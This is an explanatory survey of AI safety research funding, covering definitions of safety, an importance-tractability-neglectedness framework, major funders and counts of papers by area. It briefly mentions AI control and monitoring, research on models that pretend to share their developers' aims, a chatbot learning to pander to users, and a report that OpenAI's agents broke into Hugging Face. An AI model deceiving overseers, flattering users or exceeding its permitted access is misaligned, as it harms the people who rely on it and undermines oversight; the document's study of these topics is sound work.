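# Research investment priorities in AI safety: control of learned systems, verification and other under-funded areas

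## What makes a safety research area under-funded?

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems cause harm and how people can prevent it. Its subjects range from chatbots that reinforce a user's delusions to robots that work beside people and future systems that might escape human control. AI companies, governments, charities and universities all pay for this research. They decide separately what to fund, and some topics get far more work than others. Setting investment priorities means judging where more money or more people would prevent the most harm.

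That judgement has grown more urgent as AI spreads. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, reported that revenue from the most advanced models had grown by over 400% in a year and that investment in AI capabilities was still outpacing work on safety.

Most of the systems in question are learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data or experience rather than from rules a programmer wrote by hand. A programmer can read a hand-written rule and say what it will do, but nobody can yet do the same for the billions of numbers inside a large trained model. Much of safety research exists because of this problem.

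### Who builds AI, who uses it and who bears the harm

A developer is a company that trains AI models. An adopter is a business or public body that uses other people's models in its own products or operations, such as a bank that uses a rented language model to answer customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines developers more broadly, as any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI, which would include the bank if it retrained the rented model on its own records. The narrower definition is useful because it separates the few companies that shape a model from the many that use it. Deployment is the step at which a system goes into operational use.

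Besides developers and adopters, an AI system affects its users and people who never use it but are subject to its decisions. A loan applicant, for example, may not know that a model scored the application.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts who was most vulnerable to AI's risks and who was most responsible for addressing them. They used the Delphi method, a repeated anonymous survey in which panel members see each other's reasons and may revise their answers. On a five-point scale, users and other affected people received median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all of 24 risks. Their median responsibility ratings were only 2 or 3 for most risks, while developers of general-purpose models and governance bodies such as regulators received 4 or 5. These ratings are opinions, and the experts agreed less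 on ratings in the middle of the scale than on those at its ends. But if the panel is roughly right, the people who lose most from missing research have little say over research budgets.

Adopters also share responsibility. AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human oversight. Casper and Mindermann describe risk management for these agents as spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects, none of which can make an agent safe alone.

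### What counts as safety research

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends a broad definition, under which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. This definition covers work on bias, privacy and misinformation as well as work on losing control of advanced AI. In practice, many researchers reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems. Others treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline of finding and reducing hazards in engineered systems, a view that excludes philosophical and policy work that uses no engineering method.

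Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for a broad definition of AI safety largely on practical grounds. The boundary of a field influences which projects funders compare and which experts policymakers hear, so an arbitrary boundary can keep money away from work that would prevent more harm. They also answer the worry that their definition includes everything. Research on whether an AI-assisted government is legitimate, for example, can fall outside it because such research need not be about harm.

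The number of papers that count as safety research depends heavily on the definition. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to sort conference papers under a narrow definition, centred on highly capable systems and on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Silva then compared the result with an earlier classification based on a broad definition. Of the 1,882 papers that the earlier study had classed as safety, only 27.3% kept the label. Another 31.0% moved to a class for reliability and explanation, which included robustness and verification, and 32.1% moved to general machine learning. This last group included work on conservative reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error or from recorded data while steering it away from actions whose results it cannot estimate well.

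Much of the research on keeping learned systems within limits and proving what they will do counts as safety research only under a broad definition. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found that safe reinforcement learning, which deals with controlling agents under constraints in uncertain environments, was one of four main clusters. The search terms included "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", so some of the review's breadth came from how the papers were selected.

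The narrow definition does, however, keep general reliability gains from counting as safety, which is why Silva put reliability in a separate class. A developer that counted every accuracy improvement as safety spending could hide a shortfall. A sensible way to look for gaps is to define safety broadly and then count each area within it separately.

### Specification, verification and two kinds of control

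Much of the vocabulary comes from systems engineering, and the definitions here follow the Singapore Consensus glossary. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. For a warehouse robot that has learned its routes by trial and error, it might include never coming within one metre of a person while moving faster than walking pace. Verification means giving evidence or proof that the robot meets its specification, whether through thousands of test runs or a mathematical argument that covers every position it could occupy.

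Validation means checking that the specification and the finished robot serve the people who need them. A robot could keep its specified distance and still park in front of the fire exit. Casper and Mindermann distinguish validation ("did I build the right system?") from verification ("did I build the system right?"). Assurance is the whole process of establishing that a system performs as intended, including design and implementation. External verification is checking by someone who does not own or operate the system, such as a regulator examining a developer's claims about its model.

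For language models, the first problem is often writing the specification. Distance from a person can be measured as a number, but nobody has a comparable measure for "do not mislead the user". Casper and Mindermann give the example of a chatbot that is trained to say things users approve of and can learn to pander to their opinions. Such a chatbot might pass every check against its literal objective and still serve its users badly.

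"Control" has two meanings, and the difference matters when someone counts papers or grants. To an engineer, control is steering by feedback. Cruise control, for example, repeatedly measures a car's speed and adjusts the throttle to keep it at the target, even on a hill. Safe learning-based control lets a learned system do the steering while keeping the machine or process within stated safety limits. One method is to add a safety filter, which checks each action the learned system proposes and replaces any that would break a limit.

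In work on AI agents, control usually means monitoring a system after its developer has built it and intervening where necessary. For example, a person or a second model reads what the agent is doing and blocks a suspicious command. This too can be a feedback loop, but the engineer often has equations for how the car responds to the throttle and a limit on something an instrument can measure, whereas the agent's overseer has a record of text and commands and must infer their purpose. Progress on one problem may therefore not carry over to the other.

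The Singapore Consensus mainly concerns general-purpose AI and leaves out narrow systems such as self-driving cars. So if a control problem is missing from its agenda, that isn't evidence that the problem has enough funding.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

A safety research area is under-funded if money moved into it would prevent more harm than the same money prevents where it is now. An area can therefore have a small budget without being under-funded.

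The usual tool for making that comparison has three parts. Importance is how much good would come of solving the problem. Tractability is how much progress a given amount of extra money or effort would bring. Neglectedness is how little money and effort the area receives compared with the size of the problem. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from an organisation that gives careers advice, turns these into quantities that multiply together:

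good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The middle quantities cancel. The last bracket measures neglect, since an extra dollar is a larger percentage increase for a poorly funded area than for a well-funded one.

Whether an area is under-funded depends on what the next dollar would achieve, and the average return on past dollars can be a poor guide to that. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so returns usually diminish. 80,000 Hours thinks they most likely diminish logarithmically, meaning that each doubling of resources produces about the same amount of progress. Suppose a field has grown from $1 million to $128 million. The extra $127 million paid for seven doublings, at an average of about $18 million each. The next doubling would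 cost $128 million, so a funder who relied on the average would expect about seven times too much progress per dollar.

The following figures are hypothetical. Area A receives $100 million, and solving it would remove 10% of the expected harm from AI. Area B receives $10 million, and solving it would remove 4%. In both areas, the return on an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the money already spent, and a 1% increase in funding solves about 0.1% of the problem. In the last column, B is instead ten times less tractable.

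| Effect of the next $100,000 | Area A | Area B | Area B, if ten times less tractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in the area's funding | 0.1% | 1% | 1% |
| Share of the problem solved | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Share of all expected harm removed | 0.001% | 0.004% | 0.0004% |

Suppose research area B is 40% as important as area A but receives a tenth of the funding. If the two are equally tractable, the next dollar does four times as much good in B as in A. If B is only a tenth as tractable, the next dollar does two and a half times as much good in A. The returns are equal when B is a quarter as tractable as A.

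Research areas often stay under-funded because researchers have looked at them and found no promising approach. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which it links to almost two thirds of global ill health. Few institutes study its underlying causes, partly because many scientists believe the problem is very hard. 80,000 Hours considers neglect a good sign only when others neglect an area "for bad reasons". One such reason may be that published research is a public good, meaning that many people can use it at once and its producers cannot easily exclude those who did not pay. A company may pass over a promising project because its rivals would share the benefit, regardless of how hard the project is.

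According to *is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, neglect is a weaker predictor of the value of extra money when other funders' values are closer to one's own. If those funders want the same things and choose well, they have already taken the best opportunities, so a small budget is weak evidence that they missed something. Neglect is a stronger signal when comparing areas of similar importance and tractability.

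Tractability also depends on how much money is added. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 specialists whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances in an area. To measure importance, it asked whether solving the area's core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of harm on the scale of more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses. It multiplied the two ratings and left out neglectedness. An extra $10 million is about three and a half doublings for a field that has $1 million, but about a seventh of a doubling for one that has $100 million. Respondents who know the budgets will already have accounted for this difference in their tractability ratings, so a separate neglectedness term would count it twice. However, it is unclear whether respondents do know the budgets.

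Eight areas in that survey were rated important but not tractable with $10 million, including the security of AI supply chains and work on how models reason internally. O'Brien and colleagues think such areas probably need larger programmes over more years. The smooth curve in the worked example doesn't fit them. If a field needs an expensive laboratory before anyone can start, its first dollars may achieve very little, however neglected it is.

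How broadly an area is defined can also affect how neglected it looks. 80,000 Hours warns that well-chosen narrow problems score better than broad ones, as malaria does compared with global health. "Verifying collision-avoidance software for drones" will look more neglected than "AI safety" partly because it is a narrower category. Relevant work done under other names is also easy to miss. Most progress against ageing probably comes from general biomedical research, and a robot maker's engineers may solve safety problems without their work appearing in any tally of AI safety grants.

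### Neglect relative to deployment

Another way to look for gaps is to compare the research effort on a kind of AI system with how many people, organisations and decisions depend on it, and with what is at stake when it fails. An area is neglected relative to deployment if use is well ahead of the research needed to make it safe. Deployment-stage research, which studies how systems behave and fail once people are using them, is an obvious place to apply this test.

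Research dollars per user is a misleading way to compare areas because it ignores how severe a failure would be. It would rank a restaurant-recommendation chatbot with 50 million users above dosing software in 200 hospitals. Saeri and colleagues point out that the same technical failure can be negligible in one sector and catastrophic in another. Their panel rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors overall, and accommodation and food services among the less vulnerable. Multiplying users by the harm per failure would be a better measure, but Bengio and colleagues report that systematic data on how common and how severe AI harms are remain limited for most risks.

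Health research has far better data than AI safety, but it has still not settled on a ratio of funding to disease burden. *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research* disputes the common view that the two should be proportional. One study it cites criticised the World Health Organization for giving 87% of its budget from 1994 to 2007 to infectious diseases, which accounted for less than 15% of the global burden.

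Under-funding is hard to identify partly because some problems are readier for research than others. A comparison of British research spending with disease burden, *National Institute for Health Research (NIHR) Health Technology Assessment (HTA) Programme*, cites an analysis of 50 years of American data. That analysis associated higher funding with a lower burden for heart disease and stroke, but found no clear association for cancer or diabetes. The British programme also spent relatively little on cancer, but large charities were already funding cancer research, so cancer would have wrongly appeared neglected to anyone who looked only at the programme's budget.

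*Are the Norwegian health research investments in line with the disease burden?* raises two more difficulties that also apply to AI. A low disease burden may be the result of earlier research, and similarly, an AI system that rarely fails may be a reason to keep funding the work behind it. A disease burden can also persist because patients do not get good treatments that already exist. Casper and Mindermann judge that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods. In those cases, heavy use and frequent harm point to a failure to apply known methods, and funding new research would not be the obvious solution.

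The comparison is also uninformative before deployment, because an unreleased model has no users and no record of harm. Any budget above zero would make research on its dangers look lavishly funded. Some of that research must still happen before release, because it is meant to inform the decision whether to release the model.

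## Who pays for AI safety research, and how much?

Philanthropies, AI developers and governments pay for AI safety research. Philanthropic grants are the easiest to trace because funders and recipients often announce them. Developers mostly pay researchers on their own staff and rarely publish what those teams cost.

Philanthropic funding for AI safety has grown very fast. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts donations in 2017 at about $9 million. In 2025 a single funder, Coefficient Giving, gave over $400 million, and it plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. 80,000 Hours' best guess is that all philanthropies together had given under $5 billion by mid-2026. These figures are not fully independent of the funder, since Coefficient supplied the 2025 number privately and is both 80,000 Hours' main source of money and the author's former employer. Still, growth on this scale weakens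 any claim that AI safety as a whole is neglected. Which areas the money reaches matters more, and that depends on who distributes it.

### Coefficient Giving and other philanthropies

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, makes grants and advises other donors. Its main backer is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient managing director Luke Muehlhauser (writing as lukeprog, 2026) expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026, plus additional grants from dozens of other funders. That sum covers governance and policy as well as technical research.

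Coefficient Giving's staff find projects by choosing among proposals that researchers send in, renewing earlier grants, or identifying a gap and recruiting someone to fill it. By May 2026 they had shifted effort towards recruiting founders, and had closed an open call for proposals to free up time. *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient's call for people to start new safety initiatives, continues this shift. The change gives staff more say over topics and researchers less opportunity to get their own ideas funded.

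Open Philanthropy (2025) published a list of technical topics it wanted to fund. They included tests of how well people can oversee untrustworthy AI agents, experiments on models that pretend to share their developers' aims, and several ways of interpreting a model's internal workings. Most of the topics concern language models, so the list offered little for engineers working on safe learning-based control of machines.

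Hazell (2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide direct AI safety grants. According to 80,000 Hours, they rely mostly on rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants, and use numerical estimates less than funders in some other fields do. They probably make little explicit use of the formula that multiplies importance, tractability and neglectedness in most decisions.

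The shortage of grantmakers also affects what an extra dollar achieves. Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient to direct over $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, the money usually sits in an account for another year. He was recruiting at the time, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. In the comments on his post, the writer Scott Alexander objected that five named organisations could already put another $10 million to good use. Muehlhauser replied that some groups want to depend less on Coefficient, some would use the money well but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard, and others are waiting for staff to assess them.

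If Muehlhauser is right, an area can have a small budget only because nobody at a funder has had time to look at it. That would be neglect for a bad reason, in 80,000 Hours' sense, but giving the same funder more money would not fix it quickly.

University grants are usually much smaller than the sums that non-profits receive. Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi received $412,500 over two years from the philanthropy Coefficient Giving to make AI agents safer and more reliable, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025). Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropy, offered $300,000 to $1 million in a 2026 call for methods to detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models, according to Ohio State's *Event Recap*. The research non-profit FAR.AI secured commitments of over $30 million in 2025 from several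 funders, including Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

Some AI safety funding goes to non-technical work. In autumn 2026, Astralis Foundation's funding call *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered around $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can help make AI safer.

### Resolution and other new organisations

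In July 2026 Resolution, a non-profit launched the month before, announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", Pirate Wires (2026) reported. Resolution will receive $108 million unconditionally, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. Counting the full $160 million as 2026 spending would overstate the field's budget.

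The grant pays for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Resolution wants to find either stronger reasons to be confident that a very capable system is aligned, or evidence of why alignment is hard. It plans to hire theorists and experimenters who will use AI models to speed up mathematical reasoning. It will also run small and medium-sized experiments, but no large training runs. Salaries will be well above those at non-profits and universities, though Resolution says it can't match the shares that leading developers give their staff.

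Coefficient chose to fund Resolution, which will choose most of the projects. A small part of the base grant will go to researchers elsewhere. The process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmed grant. Quick decisions help when researchers have other job offers, but six weeks leaves little time for outside experts to examine a proposal of this size.

Resolution's grant would fund about 390 grants the size of the one to Poupart and Ganapathi. Resolution argues for concentrating the money because developers have tight feedback loops and far more resources, so a rival effort needs many good researchers and a lot of computing power in one place. This argument is plausible for theoretical work that AI can help automate, but weaker for problems that differ between hospitals or factories, where many separate teams may learn more.

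Another new body, the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, aims to draw on mathematicians in particular. Jacob Tsimerman announced it in September 2026, shortly after winning a Fields Medal. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) reports Tsimerman's view that a treaty to slow AI would probably do far more for safety, especially in the short term, than better mathematical theory. Gowers, who sits on the institute's scientific advisory panel, still thinks the work is worth doing. If mathematicians cut the chance of extinction by 0.1%, the expected saving would exceed eight million lives. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes the 0.1%, and a funder would need evidence for that tractability estimate most of all.

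### Government programmes

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, an international grant programme. The programme opened in July 2025 with over £15 million and has since grown to £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Its backers include Canadian and Australian government institutes, philanthropies, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Another partner is the British research agency ARIA, which also has its own Safeguarded AI programme.

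AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the strength of the team, then shortlisted 101. The shortlisted applicants refined their plans and budgets, and expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. AISI funded 60 of them, at most 7.5% of all applications. The low success rate may mean that good ideas went unfunded or that many proposals were weak. The shortlist figures don't show that hundreds of fundable projects missed out.

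AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals: preventing AI systems from taking actions that threaten collective security even if they attempt them, and designing systems that do not attempt them. It organises research questions under these goals by academic discipline, and applicants may propose others. The first awards fund varied work, including a study by economists of how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and a Stanford group's test of a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Using outside reviewers makes AISI's judgements somewhat more independent. Both goals concern misaligned systems, so they leave out most everyday failures.

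In the US, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for dangerous properties before release. Founders Pledge (2026), a charity that advises donors, describes CAISI and AISI as small teams that depend on developers' voluntary cooperation. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed the US government to evaluate the most advanced models for cyber capabilities before release, with up to 30 days of early access. Such tests assess one model at a time and don't replace research on general methods, so an increase in CAISI's testing budget would be weak evidence that American public research on safety had grown.

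### What developers pay for

A developer decides what its own safety researchers study, and it may prefer problems that block its next product. These researchers have a large advantage over outsiders because they can access models before release, when findings can still change the decision to release them.

Developers also pay for some outside research. Their contributions to the Alignment Project go through AISI's selection process, which limits the donors' influence over topics. Other schemes are tied more closely to the developer. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 per project in credits for Tinker, the company's model-training service. The credits support safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Suggested topics include safeguards that survive later retraining, filters that remove hazardous material from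 training data, and estimates of the worst damage a released model could do.

Researchers can propose other subjects, but credits for one company's training service are useful only to projects that need to train models, and they can't be used to pay salaries. The credits also probably cost Thinking Machines less than their face value, so adding $50,000 of credits to $50,000 of cash would exaggerate the support.

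### Why the totals disagree

Three American funders each had a figure of about $1 billion for 2026, but the money paid for very different things. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives the recent commitments of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* gives the company's own figure.

| Funder | What the $1 billion covers | Period |
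|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | AI grants, both technical and policy | Planned for 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Grant commitments for all causes, of which it has paid out hundreds of millions | Eight months to about the end of November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Subsidised access to its cybersecurity models, with training, technical support and partnerships | Announced September 2026 |

These add up to $3 billion, but only Coefficient's share is mainly for AI safety, and part of that is for policy. Research on AI risks falls under the OpenAI Foundation's AI Resilience programme, one of its three initial priorities, which also include life sciences. The Foundation also gave $50 million to 163 American non-profits working in community services, the arts and local journalism, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). OpenAI's $1 billion mostly pays for use of the company's products, though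 it may well make hospitals and utilities safer from hackers.

A tally can also count the same money twice. *Grantmaking* describes a FAR.AI grant programme that passes on $12 million from Open Philanthropy to researchers nominated by experts. A tally that includes both the original grant and the smaller ones would record $24 million. OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project could likewise appear under both company and government spending. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants, draws on public sources, so it omits private grants. 80,000 Hours thinks those are a small part of philanthropic funding.

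The biggest gap is developers' own spending. Even an outsider with full access to the accounts would have to decide what to count. If a safety team runs its experiments on chips that the company bought for training products, the total could include the purchase price of those chips, the electricity, or what a customer would have paid for the same computing time. Some research also serves both products and safety. For example, training a model to reliably follow instructions reduces some harms and makes the model easier to sell. Whether such work counts depends on the definition of safety, and Silva's reclassification of conference papers suggests how much that choice could change the total.

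Headcounts have the same weakness. A commenter on lukeprog's post extended earlier estimates to get about 1,400 people working full-time on AI safety. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that this was probably too low, because the earlier estimates undercounted staff at AI developers and missed academics doing relevant work.

### The money compared with deployment

ChatGPT alone has 1 billion users, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*. Coefficient's planned spending for 2026 is about one dollar per user. This ratio gives a sense of scale, but it is a poor guide to how much funding is needed.

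Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. All philanthropic funding for AI safety up to mid-2026 added up to no more than a third of 1% of that value. A company's market value reflects the profits investors expect over many years, so this percentage isn't the share of AI spending that goes to safety. Counting developers' spending on their own safety teams would also raise it, perhaps by a lot.

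Comparing growth rates avoids part of this problem. If Coefficient carries out its plan, its AI safety spending will rise about two and a half times between 2025 and 2026. The Singapore Consensus reported that revenue from the most advanced models had risen more than fivefold in a year. The periods may not match exactly, but the largest philanthropic funder appears to be falling behind the industry, even though its budget is growing at a rate that is rare in research funding.

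### Money from AI shares

Equity in AI companies may become a much larger source of funding. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 ($140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares), according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation granted about $41 million that year, or 0.025% of the stake's value. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity.

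Forecasts of donations from this wealth are large and uncertain. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports Berger's projection that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list. 80,000 Hours cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate of $37 billion to $100 billion a year from Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation. Both forecasts cover donations to all causes. If 1% went to AI safety, the field would gain $370 million to $1 billion a year, at most matching Coefficient's plan for 2026. An extra $2 billion a year would require between 2% and 5.5% of the donations. 80,000 Hours expects billions for AI safety because hundreds of people at the two companies care about it, but donors haven't yet committed that share.

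The value of the pledges also changes with the market. Pillai, in *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy*, valued Anthropic's 5% at $48 billion in October 2026. At the November listing price, it was worth about $75 billion. The increase is more than five times everything philanthropies had given to AI safety by the middle of the year, and a fall in the share price could erase it just as quickly.

In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen asked roughly five people who know the field how likely it was that Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading developers would lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. Chen co-founded Manifund, which helps donors fund AI safety projects. One respondent reported an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, but would personally have guessed higher. These are informal guesses. An 80% fall in value would cut the OpenAI Foundation's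 $167 billion to about $33 billion and Anthropic's pledged shares from $75 billion to $15 billion.

Either amount could still pay for all of today's philanthropic research for years. The more immediate danger is to organisations that have hired staff expecting rapid growth. Having several donors would protect them less than usual, because the donors could all lose money at the same time. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder and another major safety donor, also have much of their wealth in AI. Resolution currently depends on Coefficient alone, though it hopes to find other funders later.

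Another problem, Stan points out, is that outside scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how much those companies are worth. Redwood Research, one of two groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. That grant didn't come from OpenAI, and there is no evidence that it softened Redwood's findings. But as more safety funding comes from shares in AI developers, more of the people who check those companies will have funders who lose money when a damaging finding lowers the share price.

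One of Chen's respondents questioned how much a crash would matter, since safety funding might be worth far less if AI had stalled. That may be true of funding for research on systems more capable than any now in use. But research on a bank's customer-service model or a hospital's dosing software would still be valuable, because these systems would stay in use, with the same faults, after the crash.

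## Which areas have few published papers?

Funders rarely report how much they spend on each area of AI safety research. Published papers are easier to count, so researchers use them as a rough guide to how much work an area receives. A low count may mean that an area lacks funding, but it may also mean that its researchers publish elsewhere, describe their work in other terms or keep their results inside a company.

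### Papers at the main machine learning conferences

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at annual conferences. Three of the most important are ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, which accept between 20% and 30% of submissions. A 2026 count covered the 55,794 papers these conferences had accepted since 2019, excluding NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place.

A language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek used each paper's title and abstract to classify it into one of four classes: safety, ethics and fairness, reliability and explanation, or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers (4.2%) in the safety class, which centred on advanced models and misalignment. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 (9 papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers).

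Silva did a similar count of 69,290 papers from ten conferences, some of them on language processing or ethics. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Both counts also group the safety papers by area, and some of those areas appear below.

| Area | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2019–2026 | Silva, ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how models work internally) | 657 | 761 |
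| Alignment training (teaching models to behave as intended) | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness (withstanding inputs designed to cause errors) | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) | 286 | 422 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
| Monitoring | 53 | 18 |
| Multi-agent safety (risks when several AI systems interact) | 45 | 19 |
| Control (overseeing AI agents and intervening) | 9 | 2 |
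| All safety papers, including areas not listed | 2,328 | 2,182 |

Monitoring, multi-agent safety and control together make up 4.6% of the safety papers at the three conferences and 1.8% of those in Silva's data. Interpretability and alignment training make up about half of the safety papers in each count.

The agreement between the two counts is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share many papers and both relied on DeepSeek models. Each paper also counts under only one main area, so a paper that uses interpretability to monitor a model is left out of the monitoring total if the classifier files it under interpretability.

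### Verification and control engineering

The three-conference count does not include verification among its 17 areas. Silva's 19 areas also exclude it, because Silva classed it as reliability research. Neither count therefore shows how many papers there are on verification.

Safe learning-based control is also hard to find in these counts, because control engineers have their own conferences. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller et al., 2026) reviews a series of sessions on the subject at one of them, the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control. From 2016 to 2025, the series had 30 sessions and 182 papers, with authors from more than 100 institutions. The whole field must be much larger, though some of its papers aim to improve performance rather than safety.

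Schoellig and colleagues also found that the share of papers with "learning" in their titles grew at three control conferences between 2010 and 2025. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) had already described a steep rise in work on safe learning methods for real robots. Both control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers contributed to this rise.

The literature review *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019) covered 83 papers. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) covered 18, more than half of them from 2022 or early 2023. The later review had a narrower subject, neural networks that make a sequence of decisions, and aimed for a wide variety of approaches more than a complete list, so its lower count doesn't mean that verification research shrank.

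Much of the related research appears outside AI conferences. Of the 144 papers in *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), 38.2% came from software engineering venues and 19.4% from AI venues. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviewed 112 studies of safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Only 31 of them were conference papers of any kind.

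Monitoring also has a larger literature than the conference counts suggest. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) drew on 136 studies, including 36 from sources such as preprints, company white papers, blogs and tool documentation. That is more than twice the 53 monitoring papers at the three conferences, but the review covered all kinds of machine learning systems, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

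Only about 10% of the 383 papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed presented algorithms with mathematical proofs, usually from the perspective of verification. Many of those papers had no experiments, and the algorithms that researchers had tested often lacked proofs. Researchers also did relatively little real-world testing of robots and other physical systems. These findings suggest that safe learning-based control had a bigger shortage of real-world trials than of theory or simulation, though the balance may have changed since the search ended in November 2023.

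The reviews show that researchers are working on verification and safe learning-based control, but not whether there is enough of this research for the systems in use. Expert rankings are more useful for judging that.

### Company and university papers

Comparing what different institutions publish can also reveal gaps. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had at least one author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. With the help of a language model, the researchers classed 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research. Of these, 383 came from companies and 795 from universities.

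AI papers often have dozens of authors at several institutions, so counting every paper in full for each institution would inflate the totals. Strauss and colleagues therefore used fractional authorship. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI is credited with half the paper and half its citations. The totals exclude the shares of co-authors outside the eleven institutions. By this count, the 9,439 papers equal 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers. The method assumes that every author contributed equally, which is often untrue, but it gives a fairer comparison than full counting.

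Company safety research concentrated on aligning models and on testing and evaluating them, mostly before release. Strauss and colleagues used two language models to estimate what share of the testing papers dealt substantively with systems already in use, and the estimates ranged from about 15% to 35%. Research on bias came mainly from universities. Only four papers in the collection addressed moderation and filtering, even though companies use both widely to block harmful requests and answers.

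Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-stakes uses and risks, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. After the authorship adjustment, they found 67 company papers and 217 university papers, or 4% and 6% of each group's generative AI papers, not just its safety papers.

| Words in the title or abstract related to | Company papers | University papers | Share classed as safety and reliability |
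|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 38% |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 18% |
| Factual and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 55% |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and reward hacking | 6 | 16 | 38% |

These figures are rough because they come from keyword searches. The medical search used terms such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would miss a paper on diagnosis that mentioned patients but none of the search terms. The searches also picked up papers that had little to do with safety. Only 26% of the medical matches and 18% of the finance matches were safety and reliability research.

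It is also unclear what percentage would be high enough. Comparing companies with universities is more informative because the same search terms applied to both. Universities published 2.3 papers for every company paper overall, but about six for every one on medicine. Companies therefore published relatively little on medical uses, even for a small literature.

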